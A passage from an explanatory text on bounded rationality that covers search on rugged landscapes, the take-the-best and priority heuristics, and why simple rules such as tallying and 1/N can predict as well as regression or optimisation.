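The participants' main fault was giving up on local improvements too early. Someone with ten symbols has ten neighbouring combinations to try, and if two of them are better than her present one, three tries will miss both nearly half the time (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.47). If she then concludes she is on a peak and jumps elsewhere, she abandons a good position. Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite fault, that people search too narrowly and get stuck early, but in those tasks people mostly divided resources between two options and had no combinations to explore.

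Good results also reduced exploration when people worked in teams. *Search behavior of individuals working in teams*, by Giannoccaro, Galesic and colleagues, used the same method, with ten features of a tablet computer, 25 trials and K set at 1, 4 or 8. Its results come from 150 Italian students in groups of five, who could see their teammates' designs and payoffs. Students also explored less when the experimenters told them to pay close attention to their teammates' choices, and more when they knew only part of the problem. The 2014 participants worked alone, so this was not an exact replication, but it supports the central finding.

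Appraisal and individual differences, as well as payoffs, affect how far people search. *Managing exploration in organizations* (Richter, Janjic and colleagues, 2023) reports four laboratory studies with 444 participants, in which people searched longer and further afield when a superior appraised their work, even though the superior told them nothing new. Appraisal by a peer or a subordinate had no such effect. *Cognitive microfoundations of search* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi) reports tests of 375 people, in which those who were better at sustaining attention searched more locally and made fewer random jumps.

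The payoffs in an NK landscape are also random, so a person who leaves the neighbourhood has no basis for choosing where to go. Real problems often have a pattern that people can learn. In *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, Vuculescu (2017) gave people a landscape with such a pattern and found that they began to make distant moves based on what they had learned about it. The 2014 results may therefore understate how well people search when they understand something about the problem.

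### Ways out of a local optimum

The simplest remedy is to change more things at once. If the café owner tries pairs of changes, she finds that breakfast with an oven pays 6, and adding the assistant then raises this to 10. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten decisions, it rises from 10 within one change to 55 within two and 175 within three. In return, the expected number of peaks at K = 9 falls from 93 to 18 and then to 6, because a combination now has to beat more rivals to be a peak.

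Very long jumps have another drawback. Kauffman and Levin considered a searcher who jumps so far that the new payoff is unrelated to the old one. On average, each improvement takes her halfway from her current rank to the top, which halves the chance that the next jump will be better. The wait therefore doubles with each improvement, and after G jumps she can expect only about log₂ G improvements, or ten in a thousand tries. Moderate jumps did better in their simulations. Changing two or three things at a time kept yielding improvements after single changes had stalled, but changing four was slower than changing three.

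A searcher who sees someone else on a high peak may try to jump there by copying that person's decisions, but she has to copy accurately. If she gets each decision right 95 per cent of the time, she copies ten decisions without a mistake 60 per cent of the time and thirty decisions only 21 per cent of the time. A single mistake can do more damage when K is larger. Copying is still useful when combined with local search. *Rugged landscapes*, a simulation study of how to put proven methods into practice, found that small local trials did well alone when K was low, and that a mixture of local trials and ready-made solutions did best as K rose.

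Another remedy is to start again from a random point, climb, and keep the best peak found. The random climber in the café ends at 000 one time in three, so the chance that five separate climbs all end there is about 0.4 per cent. Restarts suit problems people can work out on paper, such as the driver's route, but they suit a firm poorly, because it would have to dismantle what it has to begin elsewhere. They also work less well on the most rugged landscapes, where only a small fraction of starting points lead to the highest peak. At K = 2, by contrast, Kauffman and Weinberger report that the highest peaks draw climbers from the largest areas.

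The third approach is to divide the problem. If ten decisions fall into two groups of five that don't affect each other, a searcher can check all 32 combinations in each group and be sure of the global optimum after 64 trials instead of 1,024. In a 1962 paper on complexity, Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. People can work on each part of such a system almost as if the others did not exist, though this leaves some mismatch where the parts meet.

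The result is much worse if they divide the problem in the wrong place. Suppose the café owner treats breakfast and the oven as one problem and the assistant as another. Without an assistant, her best plan is to have both breakfast and the oven, and hiring then takes her to 111. If she instead groups breakfast with the assistant and leaves the oven for later, neither is worth having without the oven, and the oven is not worth having without them, so she ends up back at 000.

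Dividing the work can also help in the middle of a search. Janjic describes simulations by Nicolaj Siggelkow and Daniel Levinthal in which firms let their divisions search separately for a while and then brought the decisions back together. In the long run these firms did better than those that were always centralised or always decentralised, although they performed worse during the separation. The more the decisions interacted, the longer firms benefited from keeping the divisions separate.

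A searcher can also work on a problem in stages, settling some parts before adding others. *Dealing With Complexity* (2013) found that this is especially valuable when the most influential parts come first and the parts that depend on them come later. Under time pressure, this approach can lose its advantage over searching the whole problem at once.

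## Take-the-best: deciding on a single reason

Satisficing and local search limit how many options a person looks at. Once only two options are left, she can also limit how many facts she uses to compare them. Suppose a traveller has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. She doesn't know either population, but she knows a few things that tend to go with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Such a fact is a cue, something observable from which a person infers what she cannot observe directly. A traveller who uses take-the-best checks her cues from most to least reliable, decides on the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and ignores the rest.

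The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed this rule as a precise model of bounded rationality in Simon's sense. For cues with yes-or-no values, it has four steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she knows both, she recalls the value of her best cue for each.
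3. If one city has a positive value (one that points to a larger population) and the other does not, she stops and chooses the city with the positive value.
4. Otherwise she goes on to the next-best cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

In step 3 she treats an unknown value as negative. The first step is itself a heuristic, called the recognition heuristic.

The best cue is the one with the highest validity. If a person went through all the pairs of cities that a cue separates, and found that it pointed to the larger city in R pairs and to the smaller one in W, then

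cue validity = R / (R + W)

The formula leaves out how often the cue is any use. For that, Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculate a discrimination rate, the share of all pairs that the cue separates. If a share x of the N cities has a positive value and a share y does not,

discrimination rate = 2xy / (1 − 1/N)

Their set contains all 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. Only Berlin is the national capital, so the capital cue separates 82 pairs, or 2.4 per cent. In those pairs it always picks the larger city, because Berlin is the largest.

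| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | .02 |
| Former exposition site | .91 | .25 |
| Top-league football team | .87 | .30 |
| On the Intercity rail line | .78 | .38 |
| State capital | .77 | .30 |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | .34 |
| University | .71 | .51 |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | .30 |
| In former East Germany | .51 | .27 |

### Cities a and b

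Gigerenzer and Goldstein illustrate the rule with a person who has heard of two cities, a and b, and knows some facts about each. Her cues, numbered in order of validity, have these values:

| Cue | Validity | City a | City b |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has heard of it | .80 | yes | yes |
| Cue 1 | .90 | yes | no |
| Cue 2 | .80 | unknown | yes |
| Cue 3 | .70 | no | yes |
| Cue 4 | .60 | unknown | no |
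| Cue 5 | .51 | unknown | unknown |

With take-the-best, she checks that she has heard of both cities, looks up cue 1 for each, and picks a, using four facts in all. If she instead tallies the positive values for each city, b wins by three to two. If she weights each positive value by its validity, b still wins, by 2.3 to 1.7. But if she uses the unweighted tally and subtracts a point for each "no", the cities tie at one point each, and if she weights both the points she adds and the points she subtracts, a wins by 1.0 to 0.8. So even people who use all the information can disagree about these two cities, depending on how they count negative and missing facts.

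Take-the-best allows no trade-offs, since no number of lower cues can outweigh a higher one. An economist would normally regard that as a defect, but it spares the user a difficulty that Simon described, of weighing salary against sunshine without any rate of exchange between them. She only has to put the cues in order. Her choices also never form a cycle, because a "yes" beats an unknown value as well as a "no". They could form one if she stopped only when a "yes" was matched against a definite "no". Suppose city a beats city b on cue 1, b beats c on cue 2 and c beats a on cue 3, and she doesn't know the other values. The stricter rule would choose a over b, b over c and c over a. Under the actual rule, a's "yes" on cue 1 beats c's unknown value, so a comes first.

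### The contest over German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that ought to do better, and simulated five of them. Four were the ways of adding up cues just described: tallying, weighted tallying, and the two linear models that also subtract for negative values. The fifth was multiple regression, a standard statistical technique that weights each cue and allows for overlap between cues. They set its weights using the true population of every city.

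Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 cities and knew between 0 and 100 per cent of the cue values for those they recognised. To make recognition realistic, they asked 26 Chicago undergraduates which cities they had heard of. The familiar cities were larger than the unfamiliar ones in about 80 per cent of comparisons, so the simulation made recognition equally predictive of size. For each combination of recognition and knowledge, they simulated 500 people, each of whom judged all 3,403 pairs of cities, making about 858 million inferences for take-the-best alone.

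| Method | Correct inferences (per cent) | Cue values looked up per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8 | 5.9 |
| Weighted tallying | 65.8 | 20 |
| Multiple regression | 65.7 | 20 |
| Tallying | 65.6 | 20 |
| Weighted linear model | 62.3 | 20 |
| Unweighted linear model | 62.1 | 20 |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 64.7 | 5.6 |
| Take-the-last (most recently useful cue first) | 64.5 | 5.3 |

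The accuracy figures are averages over people who knew from 10 to 100 per cent of the cue values. Among those who knew them all, regression was slightly ahead, at 69.4 per cent against 69.1. The results are best read as a tie in accuracy between four methods, with take-the-best needing less than a third of the information.

Most of the cities have more negative values than positive ones, so the two linear models could score a familiar city below one the simulated person had never heard of. This is why they did worse, and it has little to do with deciding on a single reason. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein reran both models with a rule to always choose a familiar city over an unfamiliar one, the whole gap disappeared.

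The rule that consults cues at random lost only about one point, so cue order mattered less on these data than one might expect. It also needed slightly fewer look-ups than take-the-best, because the most valid cues tend to separate few pairs. Take-the-last had won an early run by about 10 points because Gigerenzer and Goldstein presented the pairs systematically, starting with the largest city against all the others, so the cue that had just worked was likely to work again. They then shuffled the pairs and repeated the test.

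One set of cities cannot establish that the rule works elsewhere. The methods were also tested on the same cities that supplied their weights and validities, and tests on new data are harder and more informative. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, name two regularities on which the rule relies: cues found early matter more than those found later, and they predict what the later ones will show. Cities a and b violate the second regularity, since cues 2 and 3 both contradict cue 1.

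### Fast-and-frugal trees

Take-the-best compares two options, whereas a fast-and-frugal tree puts a single case, such as a patient, into a category. The tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite an example by the statistician Leo Breiman and three colleagues, who sorted heart-attack patients by their risk of dying soon. The doctor first asks whether the patient's systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below in the first 24 hours. If so, he is at high risk. If not, and he is no older than 62, he is at low risk. An older patient is at high risk if his heartbeat is abnormally fast and at low risk otherwise. This tree was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

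A single accuracy figure combines two errors, missing a patient in danger and raising a false alarm, and the designer of a tree can trade one for the other. Here are some invented figures for 200 patients, of whom 40 are in danger:

| Patient | Decision | In danger (40) | Not in danger (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | High risk | 20 | 5 |
| Otherwise, 62 or younger | Low risk | 4 | 85 |
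| Otherwise, fast heartbeat | High risk | 12 | 15 |
| All others | Low risk | 4 | 55 |

The doctors miss 8 of the 40 patients in danger (20 per cent) and raise a false alarm for 20 of the other 160 (12.5 per cent). If they dropped the last question and treated every older patient as high-risk, they would miss only 10 per cent, but false alarms would rise to 47 per cent. The better choice depends on the harm each error does and on how many beds the ward has, so a tree alone is not enough to decide.

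### The priority heuristic for gambles

In the city task there is a correct answer. When people choose between gambles there is only what they prefer, and Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic*, argued in 2006 that one reason decides there too. For gambles that can only win, a person following their rule would

1. compare the smallest amounts she could win, and take the gamble with the higher one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer (rounded to a convenient number such as 20 or 50);
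2. otherwise compare the probabilities of those smallest amounts, and take the gamble with the lower one if they differ by at least 10 percentage points;
3. otherwise take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Brandstätter and colleagues put the smallest gain first because earlier experiments suggested that people care more about outcomes than probabilities and try to avoid the worst outcome. To decide whether probability or the largest gain should come second, they asked 41 students in Linz to choose between gambles whose smallest gain was zero. In one problem, 88 per cent preferred a 50 per cent chance of €500 to a 10 per cent chance of €2,500. Across four such problems, an average of 81 per cent chose the more probable prize over the larger one.

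The rule reproduces a famous departure from expected utility that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people would rather have 100 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 500 million to an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. Setting the utility of nothing at zero, the first preference means that

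u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), and so 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500)

The second preference implies the reverse, so no utility scale fits both. Under the priority heuristic, the smallest gains in the first choice are 100 million and nothing. They differ by more than 50 million, so the person takes the certain sum. In the second choice, both smallest gains are nothing, and their probabilities, 89 and 90 per cent, are too close to decide the matter, so the person chooses the larger prize.

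The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has collected a good deal of evidence against the priority heuristic. In *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* (2008), he reports that it predicted fewer than half of the majority choices in three earlier data sets. Brandstätter and colleagues replied that the heuristic applies only to difficult choices, where neither gamble has more than about twice the expected value of the other, and that people use other heuristics for the rest. But one of the three data sets met that condition, and when Brandstätter and colleagues repeated part of that study, the heuristic again predicted fewer than half of the majority choices.

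Birnbaum's new experiment kept within the limits. In one pair of choices, the first is between a safe urn with 90 tickets worth $50 and 10 worth $20, and a risky urn with 90 tickets worth $100 and 10 worth $5. The smallest prizes differ by $15, more than a tenth of $100, so someone using the priority heuristic takes the safe urn. The second choice swaps the numbers of tickets, so that each urn has 10 of its better tickets and 90 of its worse ones. The smallest prizes are unchanged, so she must take the safe urn again. Anyone who pays attention to the numbers of tickets may well choose the risky urn the first time and the safe one the second. Contrary to the heuristic, the 167 students' preferences between such prizes depended strongly on the probabilities. In separate experiments, Birnbaum (2010) found systematic violations of three properties shared by all rules that compare gambles one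 attribute at a time.

The rule's correct predictions also don't show that people decide on one reason, because the information it ignores often favours the same gamble (Hilbig, 2008, *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*). The priority heuristic explains some classic puzzles neatly, but it is a poor general account of how people choose between gambles. This doesn't mean that they work out expectations. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reviews studies of what people look at before choosing, which found many brief sequences of looks, far simpler than one would expect if people were multiplying and adding.

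### Whether people use take-the-best

Experiments are needed to find out whether people use take-the-best, since simulations can show only how well it would serve them. The German psychologist Arndt Bröder asked people to play a stockbroker judging which of two companies' shares would earn more. They could buy up to four facts about the companies, in order of validity. He classified about 65 per cent of the players as users of take-the-best when the facts were expensive, and about 15 per cent when they were cheap or free.

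Bröder had told his players the validities and fixed the order of purchase. Newell and Shanks did neither in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, and watched which facts people bought. Each fact cost 1p. A correct answer paid 5p for half of the 16 participants and 10p for the others, who could therefore better afford extra facts. After 60 practice rounds, the 10p group kept buying in 64 per cent of rounds after finding a fact that distinguished between the shares, while the 5p group did so in 15 per cent. Only one of the 16 participants behaved entirely as take-the-best prescribes.

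In a second experiment, Newell and Shanks told 12 people the order of the cues. Half of them still regularly bought more facts than they needed. Some said they were unwilling to trust a single fact because a share with every fact in its favour could still lose. A third experiment, with 24 people, therefore removed chance from the outcomes. Take-the-best was now clearly the most profitable strategy, with an expected profit of about £3.50 over 120 rounds, compared with £3.00 for guessing and £1.20 for buying everything. Newell and Shanks report that 75 per cent used it, but that is 12 of the 16 people who had learned the right order, including one who mostly guessed. Of all 24 people, 11 both searched in the right order and usually stopped when they should have.

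The third experiment also included eight pairs for which the best cue was misleading, so anyone using take-the-best would get them wrong. Eleven people got all eight wrong on the computer, where each fact cost money. When the same people saw the eight pairs on paper with every fact in view, only two did.

*Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews later experiments that inferred each person's strategy from their whole series of choices. Across 11 conditions, the higher the payoff from take-the-best relative to weighing all the cues, the more people used it, with a correlation of .83. In every condition, though, a sizeable minority used the wrong strategy. People adapted well to a new task, but when the payoffs shifted after 80 rounds, most kept their old strategy, even after a hint.

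Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested whether people fall back on take-the-best when their minds are busy, using a game in which it paid slightly better than weighing all the cues. Sixty per cent of undistracted players used it, but only 26 per cent of those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. Bröder and Newell conclude that adding up a few visible cues is easy and that working out which strategy pays is hard. In a task about suspects in a crime, where players had to recall the facts from memory, distraction instead made take-the-best more common. People whose choices fitted the rule also took longer when they needed more cues to separate the suspects, as they would if they recalled cues one by one and stopped at the first that did so.

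These classifications assume that people choose among separate strategies. Bröder and Newell acknowledge that the same choices would result if everybody gathered evidence until it passed a personal threshold. Someone with a low threshold would stop at the first useful cue and appear to use take-the-best, while someone with a high threshold would keep buying cues. Current data do not clearly distinguish the two accounts, though the threshold model has the advantage of explaining why people differ so much within a single condition.

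### The cost of putting the cues in order

Gigerenzer and Goldstein counted look-ups only after the cues were in order, and critics object that ordering them is the hard part. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated in 2002 that a person would need 30,627 comparisons to work out the validities for the German cities, nine cues for each of 3,403 pairs. Michael Dougherty and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2008. The experiments give this objection some support. After 60 rounds with four cues, only one of Newell and Shanks's 16 participants both bought the facts in the right order and rated them correctly.

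Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig argued in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (2010) that people can adopt a cue order from others, and can also learn enough on their own from a handful of examples. They simulated learners who saw between two and ten objects in each of 19 real-world environments, such as house prices and homelessness rates. After seven objects, a version of take-the-best that uses cues in their original numerical form got 74 per cent of new comparisons right, compared with 76 per cent after half of all the objects. Seven cities form only 21 pairs, so nine cues would require 189 comparisons instead of the 30,627 needed for the full set of cities.

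Such small samples usually put the cues in the wrong order, but this did little harm. Among learners who had seen a few objects, accuracy correlated below .2 with how well they had ordered the cues. Getting each cue's direction right mattered more, for example knowing whether cities with higher unemployment have more or fewer homeless people. After two objects, accuracy correlated between .6 and .7 with the number of correct directions. Learners got a direction right about 60 per cent of the time after two objects and 80 per cent after ten.

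Katsikopoulos and colleagues then asked 50 Berlin students to judge the directions of 51 cues in ten of the environments, and the students were right 67 per cent of the time. Take-the-best averaged 58 per cent correct with a student's own directions and order, and 60 per cent with the majority's directions, compared with 68 per cent for a version trained on half the objects. The version using the majority's directions did as well as the trained version in seven environments. In the other three, which concerned mammals' sleep, road accidents and fuel consumption, it scored 42 per cent, worse than guessing. For example, students expected roads with higher speed limits to have more accidents, but in these data they had fewer.

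This reply disposes of the figure of 30,627, because nobody needs the exact order. It defends the 1996 rule less well. The version that did so well compared numbers, and two cities rarely have exactly the same unemployment rate, so its user nearly always decides on the first cue and hardly needs an order at all. With between five and ten objects, every method that reduced the cues to yes or no, as the 1996 rule does, was at least five points behind. Looking up cues in random order also did poorly in these environments, so a person still gains from having a rough idea of which cue is best. People do not seem to order cues strictly by validity anyway. Bröder and Newell report that practised players in the stock-market game tended to search by a cue's success, the share of all pairs they would get right if they used that cue alone and guessed whenever it failed to separate the options:

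success = validity × discrimination rate + ½ × (1 − discrimination rate)

For the German cities, the capital cue has a success of only .51, and the football cue comes first with .61.

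## Why ignoring information can improve predictions

The contest over German cities measured fitting, which is how well a rule describes cases already known. People usually need prediction, which is how well a rule does on cases not used to set it up, and the rule that fits best may not predict best.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, used the weather to show that the curve that best fits past data may not predict best. They fitted polynomials, which are curves that can bend more often the higher their degree, to New York's average temperature on each day of 2004. A 4th-degree curve missed the recorded temperatures by 5.1°F on average, and a 25th-degree curve by only 4.3°F. But when they used the curves to forecast 2005, the 4th-degree curve had the smallest error of all, and the forecasts got worse as the degree rose further. The 25th-degree curve had overfitted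 the 2004 data by following that year's warm and cold spells, which did not return on the same dates.

### Bias, variance and noise

A rule's expected squared error is its average over all the samples of data that its user might have collected. It has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true value and the rule's average prediction across those samples. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule can predict.

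Suppose the café owner wants to predict how many loaves she will sell next Monday. Her sales average 48 loaves on Mondays and 52 on Tuesdays, though she doesn't know this, and sales on each of those days have a variance of 100. If she averages her past Mondays, her prediction has no bias and, after n weeks, a variance of 100/n. If she ignores the day of the week and averages Mondays and Tuesdays together, her predictions centre on 50, a bias of 2 loaves, but she has twice as many days to average, so the variance is 50/n.

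| Weeks of records | Mondays only: bias² + variance | Both days: bias² + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 4 + 12.5 = 16.5 |
| 12 | 0 + 8.3 = 8.3 | 4 + 4.2 = 8.2 |
| 50 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

Noise adds 100 to every total error. For the first 12 weeks she predicts better by ignoring the day of the week, even though the day matters and she knows it without effort. From week 13 on, she does better by averaging only Mondays, because the variance of the Monday average keeps shrinking while the bias of the joint average remains.

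*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) uses this reasoning to argue against the common view that people who rely on heuristics give up some accuracy to save effort. It describes less-is-more effects, in which extra information or computation lowers accuracy even when it takes no effort.

### Dawes and equal weights

The American psychologist Robyn Dawes was one of several researchers who found such effects in the 1970s. His method, tallying, gives every cue the same weight. For yes-or-no cues, this means counting the cues in favour of each option. For numerical cues such as test scores, it means putting them on a common scale and adding them up. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared tallying with regression and with human judges. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is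 useless.

| Outcome | Cases and cues | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | .33 and .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 measures | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Two groups of judges predicted the grades. The judges' .19 in the last row is based on only 23 of the students. For the random-weights column, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of weights for each study, fixing only the signs so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. These weights predicted better than the judges did.

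Weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions, which decision theorists call a flat maximum. If one person counts cue X once and cue Y twice, and another does the reverse, their totals correlate at .80 even when X and Y are unrelated. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that a good forecaster mainly has to pick the right variables and add them up. Experts are good at choosing the variables. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated how severe each case was. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did.

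Dawes estimated that regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per cue to predict better than equal weights. His own results mostly agree. Regression weights predicted much better with 78 patients per test score, but equal weights predicted better in the study of grades, which had only nine students per measure. The study of teachers' ratings is a borderline case because it had 37 students per cue but used only half of them to estimate the weights. Equal weights predicted much better there.

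### The contest over 20 data sets

Gigerenzer and Brighton note a slight unfairness in these early comparisons, since regression had to predict cases it had not been fitted to and tallying did not face the same test. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in a contest over 20 sets of real data, half of them from a textbook on regression. In one, the task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from cues such as writing scores. For each method they used part of the data to set the weights, cue order or cue directions, and the rest to test predictions, a procedure known as cross-validation. These are the averages:

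| Method | Cues looked up | Correct in fitting (per cent) | Correct in prediction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |

Regression's accuracy fell nine percentage points between known and new cases, while that of each simpler method fell four. Take-the-best, which decides on the first cue that distinguishes the options, predicted new cases most accurately with less than a third of the information that regression used. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

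### Stronger opponents

Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression does not show that it would beat better learning methods. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared it with four methods widely used in psychology and computer science: a small neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its resemblance to stored ones, and the decision-tree program C4.5. They again used the 83 German cities, which give 6,806 comparisons when each pair is counted in both orders, and trained every method on a share of these comparisons.

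Take-the-best did best when the methods had seen few comparisons, and slightly worse than its rivals when they had seen most of them. Chater and colleagues concluded that the city task barely distinguishes between the methods and gives no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of the mind. They also questioned whether frugality is an advantage. A brain that processes many signals at once might combine all nine cues in a single step, and checking them one by one could even be slower.

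Gigerenzer and Brighton replied that Chater and colleagues had scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including the ones used in training. With large training samples, the test therefore mostly measured how well each method fit data it had already seen. When Brighton reran the test on unseen cities, take-the-best outperformed all the other methods at every sample size. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) report similar results for house prices, the lifespans of mammals and the number of species on the Galápagos islands, where take-the-best was ahead at most sample sizes.

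Gigerenzer and Brighton traced the advantage to variance. They compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that picks each further cue by its validity among the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version allows for overlap between cues and fits known data better. The ordinary version predicted better in one artificial environment, but the greedy version did better in another, where the cues were unrelated. Bias explained almost none of the difference in both. Ignoring the overlap between cues often gives a steadier cue order when the sample is small.

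Complex methods compared more favourably with simple ones in a larger test. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 data sets. After training on half the objects, logistic regression (a version of regression for predicting categories) was right 74.7 per cent of the time, decision trees 74.6, take-the-best 74.3 and tallying 72.5. When there were very few comparisons to learn from, tallying generally did best.

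A person who tallies can learn quickly because she has to learn only which way each cue points. Suppose a cue is right in 80 per cent of comparisons. After seeing one comparison, she has an 80 per cent chance of having its direction right, so she will judge a new comparison correctly with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

After three comparisons the figure is 0.74, and no number of further examples can raise it above 0.8.

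### Environments that suit simple rules

Whether a heuristic works depends on its ecological rationality, meaning its fit with the environment in which someone uses it. In some environments, choosing by the first cue that separates two options gives the same result as adding up all the cues. Suppose three yes-or-no cues have weights 4, 2 and 1, and a person who adds them up chooses the option with the higher total. If the options differ on the first cue, the one with the "yes" leads by 4, and the other can make up at most 2 + 1 = 3. If they tie on the first cue and differ on the second, the lead is 2, and the third cue can make up only 1. The first cue that differs therefore always determines which total is higher, as it does whenever each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights.

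Take-the-best is also the optimal rule when the cues are independent of one another given which option is larger, and the odds of each cue being right exceed the product of the odds of all later cues. For validities of .95, .80 and .60, the odds are 19, 4 and 1.5. If the first cue contradicts both of the others, the odds still favor its choice by 19 to 6, the product of 4 and 1.5.

The German cities fail this test because the second, third and fourth cues have odds of about 10, 7 and 3.5. Many other environments fail it too. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, fitted linear rules to 51 data sets with yes-or-no cues. On average, only 17 per cent of the rules had weights like 4, 2 and 1, and in most data sets almost none did. Yet the highest-weighted cue that distinguished the two options led to the same choice as the full sum in 93 per cent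 of comparisons.

The two methods agreed so often because cues that distinguish the options tend to favour the same one. In about half of the comparisons, one option was at least as good on every cue or the two were identical. In 87 per cent, knowing the order of the weights was enough to compare the sums. In Şimşek's coin example, one pile has six one-dollar, four fifty-cent and two ten-cent coins, and the other has three, five and one of the same coins. Counting from the most valuable coin down, the first pile is always ahead, by 6 to 3, 10 to 8 and 12 to 9, so the order of the coins' values is enough to show that it is worth more. With numerical cues, the first cue and the full sum agreed less often, in 83 per cent of comparisons. Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the fitted rules, so these figures show that a person can skip cues when she decides, but they do not measure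 how easily she can learn the order.

According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, take-the-best does relatively well when information is scarce, when cues differ greatly in validity, and when cues overlap, so that later ones mostly repeat earlier ones. They say tallying does well when cues are about equally valid and overlap little. Although overlap favours take-the-best over tallying, it helps tallying relative to regression, because overlapping cues make regression weights unstable. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth found in 1975 that tallying succeeds against regression when the cues are correlated, there are at most ten objects per cue, and a linear rule explains no more than half of the variation in the outcome.

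Experienced retail managers tend to treat a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. In a 2008 study by Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim, this rule identified inactive customers at least as well as a statistical model that used more of their purchase history.

### Equal shares for investors

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for showing how to choose the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given risk. To apply his method to 25 assets, an investor must use noisy records to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how each pair of returns moves together. For his own retirement savings, Markowitz used the 1/N rule, which divides the money equally among the N assets on offer.

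Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested the 1/N rule in 2009 against 14 optimising models, including Markowitz's, in seven investment problems. Each model used ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month. The researchers then moved the ten-year window forward a month and repeated the test until the data ran out. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first among the 15 methods on certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return that an investor would find equally attractive. It ranked second on turnover, the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, the extra return per unit of risk. None of the 14 models consistently beat it. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 assets, an investor would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data before Markowitz's method did better.

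Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington answered in 2010 with *In Defense of Optimization*. They blamed the short records used to estimate expected returns, because ten bad years for an asset lead to low forecasts of its returns indefinitely. When they used longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions instead, optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. The two results are compatible. An investor who relies entirely on ten years of returns may do worse than one who ignores them, but she can also give them less weight or use better evidence.

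### Good's theorem and the ideal Bayesian

The British statistician I. J. Good seemed to rule out less-is-more effects in 1967. He proved that free information can never lower the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian, someone who assigns probabilities to all the possibilities, revises them correctly when she learns something, and then takes the option with the highest expected utility. If e stands for what she might learn, then

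Σ P(e) × [best EU given e] ≥ best EU without learning e

She can always choose as she would have done without the information, so being able to change her mind can only help.

The stallholder at the summer fair, for example, has an expected utility of 44 from ice cream and 36 from sandwiches when the chance of sun is 0.6. Suppose she gets a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the weather. The forecast will be for sun with probability 0.56, in which case she orders ice cream, with an expected utility of 80. Otherwise she orders sandwiches, with an expected utility of about 33. Her expected utility before hearing the forecast therefore rises from 44 to about 59.

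Suppose instead that the forecaster is only tossing a coin, but the stallholder still believes he is right 80 per cent of the time. She will order sandwiches half the time, at random, and her expected utility will fall to 40. Good's theorem does not rule out this loss, because her probabilities are wrong. Someone who fits regression weights to a handful of cases and then treats the weights as exact makes the same mistake.

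The café owner can avoid it. Suppose she knows from other cafés that Monday and Tuesday sales typically lie about 2 loaves either side of their joint average. This knowledge is a prior, a set of probabilities that she holds before looking at her own records. The best prediction then starts at the joint average and goes part of the way towards the Monday average. The fraction to go is

4 / (4 + 50/n)

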